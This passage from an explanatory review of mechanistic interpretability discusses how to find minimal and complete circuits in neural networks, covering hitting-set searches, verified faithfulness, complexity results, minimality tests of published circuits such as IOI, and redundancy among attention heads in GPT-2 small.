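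The hitting-set search tests the removal of single components, then pairs, then larger sets, skipping any set that contains a known blocking set. After testing each size, a solver finds the smallest set that includes at least one component from every blocking set found so far. If this set is faithful, it is a smallest circuit. If not, its size is a lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit.

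Hadad and colleagues tested sets of up to three. A search of that size would find none of the quorum's blocking sets, which have at least five members, so the lower bound would be zero. Testing every set of five heads would take months even in GPT-2 small, so the search is least practical for the groups in which redundancy matters most.

Their experiments used small image networks. The components were neurons in the network for handwritten digits (MNIST), and convolutional filters in the networks for small photographs (CIFAR-10), traffic signs (GTSRB) and TaxiNet, a real-world dataset. They ran one greedy pass with two versions of the faithfulness test. One checked sampled inputs, and the other used a verifier, a program that proves a bound that holds for every input in a region. The table gives averages over 100 batches of inputs, with one circuit per batch.

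| Dataset | Circuit size, sampled | Circuits that held throughout the region, sampled | Circuit size, verified | Time, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the verified circuits held throughout the region, and they had at most a few extra components. The sampled search took less than a second per circuit. In a similar comparison that varied the replacement values, only 33–63% of the circuits found using zeros or means as replacements held for every permitted value. So a component can look dispensable on the sampled inputs, or with one replacement value, and still be needed for nearby inputs or values.

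In a further experiment with both requirements, some of the greedy circuits matched the lower bound from the hitting-set search, which proves that no smaller circuit would have worked. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers are still limited for state-of-the-art models, so these guarantees are not yet available for large language models.

### How hard the search is

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied whether any efficient algorithm could answer questions about which components belong in a circuit in general. Their proofs concern multi-layer perceptrons, with single neurons as components.

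| Problem | For one input | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit of at most u neurons | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find at most u neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find at most k neurons that hit every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Decide whether the output survives the removal of any k or fewer neurons from a set H | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
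| Find a quasi-minimal circuit | Efficient | Open |

A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one efficiently in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. For a coNP-complete problem, a counterexample is easy to check, which here is a small set of components whose removal changes the output. The Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem is probably harder still, because even checking one proposed circuit means ruling out a failure on every possible input.

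The problem remains hard even for shallow networks. Settling for a circuit close to the smallest size doesn't help either, because Adolfi and colleagues also rule out several kinds of approximation. Counting the sufficient circuits is intractable in general too. We can count 70 for the quorum only because we already know its structure.

Redundancy also exposes an ambiguity in what Adolfi and colleagues call a necessary circuit. They informally describe it as the neurons shared by all minimal sufficient circuits. Their formal definition requires only a set that contains at least one neuron from every sufficient circuit, as in the third row of the table. In the quorum, the 70 smallest sufficient circuits have no member in common, so the informal description gives an empty set, while any five members meet the formal definition.

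The fourth problem is more manageable when H is small, because one can test every subset. Twenty heads have about a million subsets, and testing them all on GPT-2 small would take around six hours at the speed Gong and colleagues report. Someone who has already narrowed a group down to 20 heads can therefore map all the redundancy among them.

Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC is unlikely to find minimal circuits in general, because it runs in polynomial time and the problem is hard. They think it is better suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which would explain why its circuits often contain superfluous parts. But the hardness results are for the worst case, and Adolfi and colleagues accept that the problem might be much easier for a particular trained network, although they think the evidence so far is against this.

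### Testing published circuits for unnecessary edges

Shi and colleagues test the minimality of a given circuit without searching for a better one. They judge whether an edge's effect is large enough to count by comparing it with the effects of edges that are presumably useless. To measure those effects, they extend the circuit with a random path from input to output, remove one of the new edges, and record how much the circuit's score changes. They repeat this 1,000 or 10,000 times, depending on the circuit.

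An edge of the original circuit counts as unnecessary if the data show that fewer than 90% of the random edges have a smaller effect than it does when removed. After a correction for the number of edges tested, one unnecessary edge is enough for the circuit to fail. This comparison replaces an arbitrary τ with a threshold suited to each circuit, but it assumes that the random paths are useless.

The table also includes the independence test from the first section and an equivalence test, which checks whether the circuit and the model are about equally likely to outperform each other.

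| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits compiled by Tracr | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Four of the six circuits are therefore minimal by this test. The two that fail come from GPT-2 small, while the others come from compiled or toy transformers. Shi and colleagues then removed edges from the failing circuits cumulatively, starting with those that mattered least. They could remove about 20% of the edges from the IOI circuit and 50% from the later-year circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

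For IOI, this does not necessarily mean Wang and colleagues included useless parts. The backup heads make the circuit more complete but can fail a test that removes one edge at a time. A circuit with all eight members of the quorum would also fail Shi and colleagues' test and could then lose half its members without any change. Repeating the test after removing the name movers would help separate useless edges from redundant ones.

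Passing the test also doesn't prove that a circuit needs every edge. The Python documentation circuit passed, yet some of its edges can be removed without affecting faithfulness. Random edges in that model have almost no effect, so an edge can have a larger effect than they do and still contribute very little.

### Small sufficient sets in a language model

*Through the Looking Glass* looks for the fewest components that can produce a single prediction. It uses a model with the same architecture as GPT-2 small and divides it into 46,080 components, which are single MLP neurons and single channels of attention heads. The search works as follows:

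1. Rank the components by how much they contribute directly to the predicted token's logit. Start with the shortest list from the top whose removal changes the prediction.
2. At the position of the prediction, zero everything outside the set and let the remaining components recompute their outputs. If the model no longer predicts the same token, find the member that has lost the most output and restore the components that supply it. Repeat until the token returns.
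3. Delete members that the set can do without, until removing any one of those left would change the token.

The search succeeded on 115 of 150 predictions, with a median of eight components. For comparison, the eight components with the highest contributions reproduced the token on only 7% of predictions, and eight random ones never did. These figures exclude the 12% of predictions for which the token embedding alone was enough.

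The failure of the top eight components is not itself evidence of redundancy, because components that write strongly to the output need inputs from earlier components that the test has zeroed. A ranking by direct contribution leaves out those earlier components, just as the highest-scoring edges in a network may not connect to each other.

Starting the search in a different place gives evidence of redundancy. A search from a random set succeeded almost as often as one from the usual starting point (85% compared with 89%) and found sets of the same median size. The two resulting sets had an overlap of 0.31, measured as shared members divided by all members of either set, and about a fifth of the pairs had no member in common. The same prediction therefore often has several small circuits, and researchers who report one of them may have found it only because of where their search began.

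Two random circuits from the quorum of four out of eight would overlap by 0.36 on average, close to the real model's 0.31, but only one pair in 70 would share no components. Such pairs are much more common in the real model, which suggests that some predictions have distinct routes instead of one pool of interchangeable parts.

These sets are sufficient in a limited sense. The model must give the same top token, but its probability can change. Every other position in the text computes normally, so attention channels in the set can still bring in information that much of the network helped compute. Zeroing can also make a set look better than it is, as described earlier. The last step deletes members until no single one can be removed, so the result is locally minimal and a smaller set may exist.

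### A smallest circuit or a complete one

A smallest circuit is easier to understand, but it can lead to wrong predictions about the model. Someone who knows only four members of the quorum would expect removing them to end the behaviour, but the other four would keep it going. Knowing all eight members, and that any four are enough, makes it possible to predict the result of all 256 possible removals.

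A list of the circuit's components is not enough to predict which removals will end the behaviour, because the same eight components could form an OR, an AND or a quorum. The prediction also requires the blocking sets (sets of components whose joint removal ends the behaviour) or a rule that generates them. If faithfulness is monotonic, a removal ends the behaviour exactly when it includes a blocking set. Mechanistic Validity recommends reporting both minimal circuits when backups exist. That is sensible for two circuits, but if any four of eight components suffice, there are 70 minimal circuits, and stating the rule is clearer.

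Some researchers may accept missing a few redundant components to keep the search manageable. Mueller replies that networks may encode some kinds of behaviour more redundantly than others, so the omissions would be systematic. Studies would then miss more of the mechanism for those behaviours.

The choice therefore depends on what the circuit is for. A report that explains how the network can produce a behaviour should give one smallest circuit, the faithfulness test it passed, and any alternatives found. If the aim is to predict what a removal will do, the report should list every component that belongs to at least one minimal circuit, and the combinations whose loss ends the behaviour.
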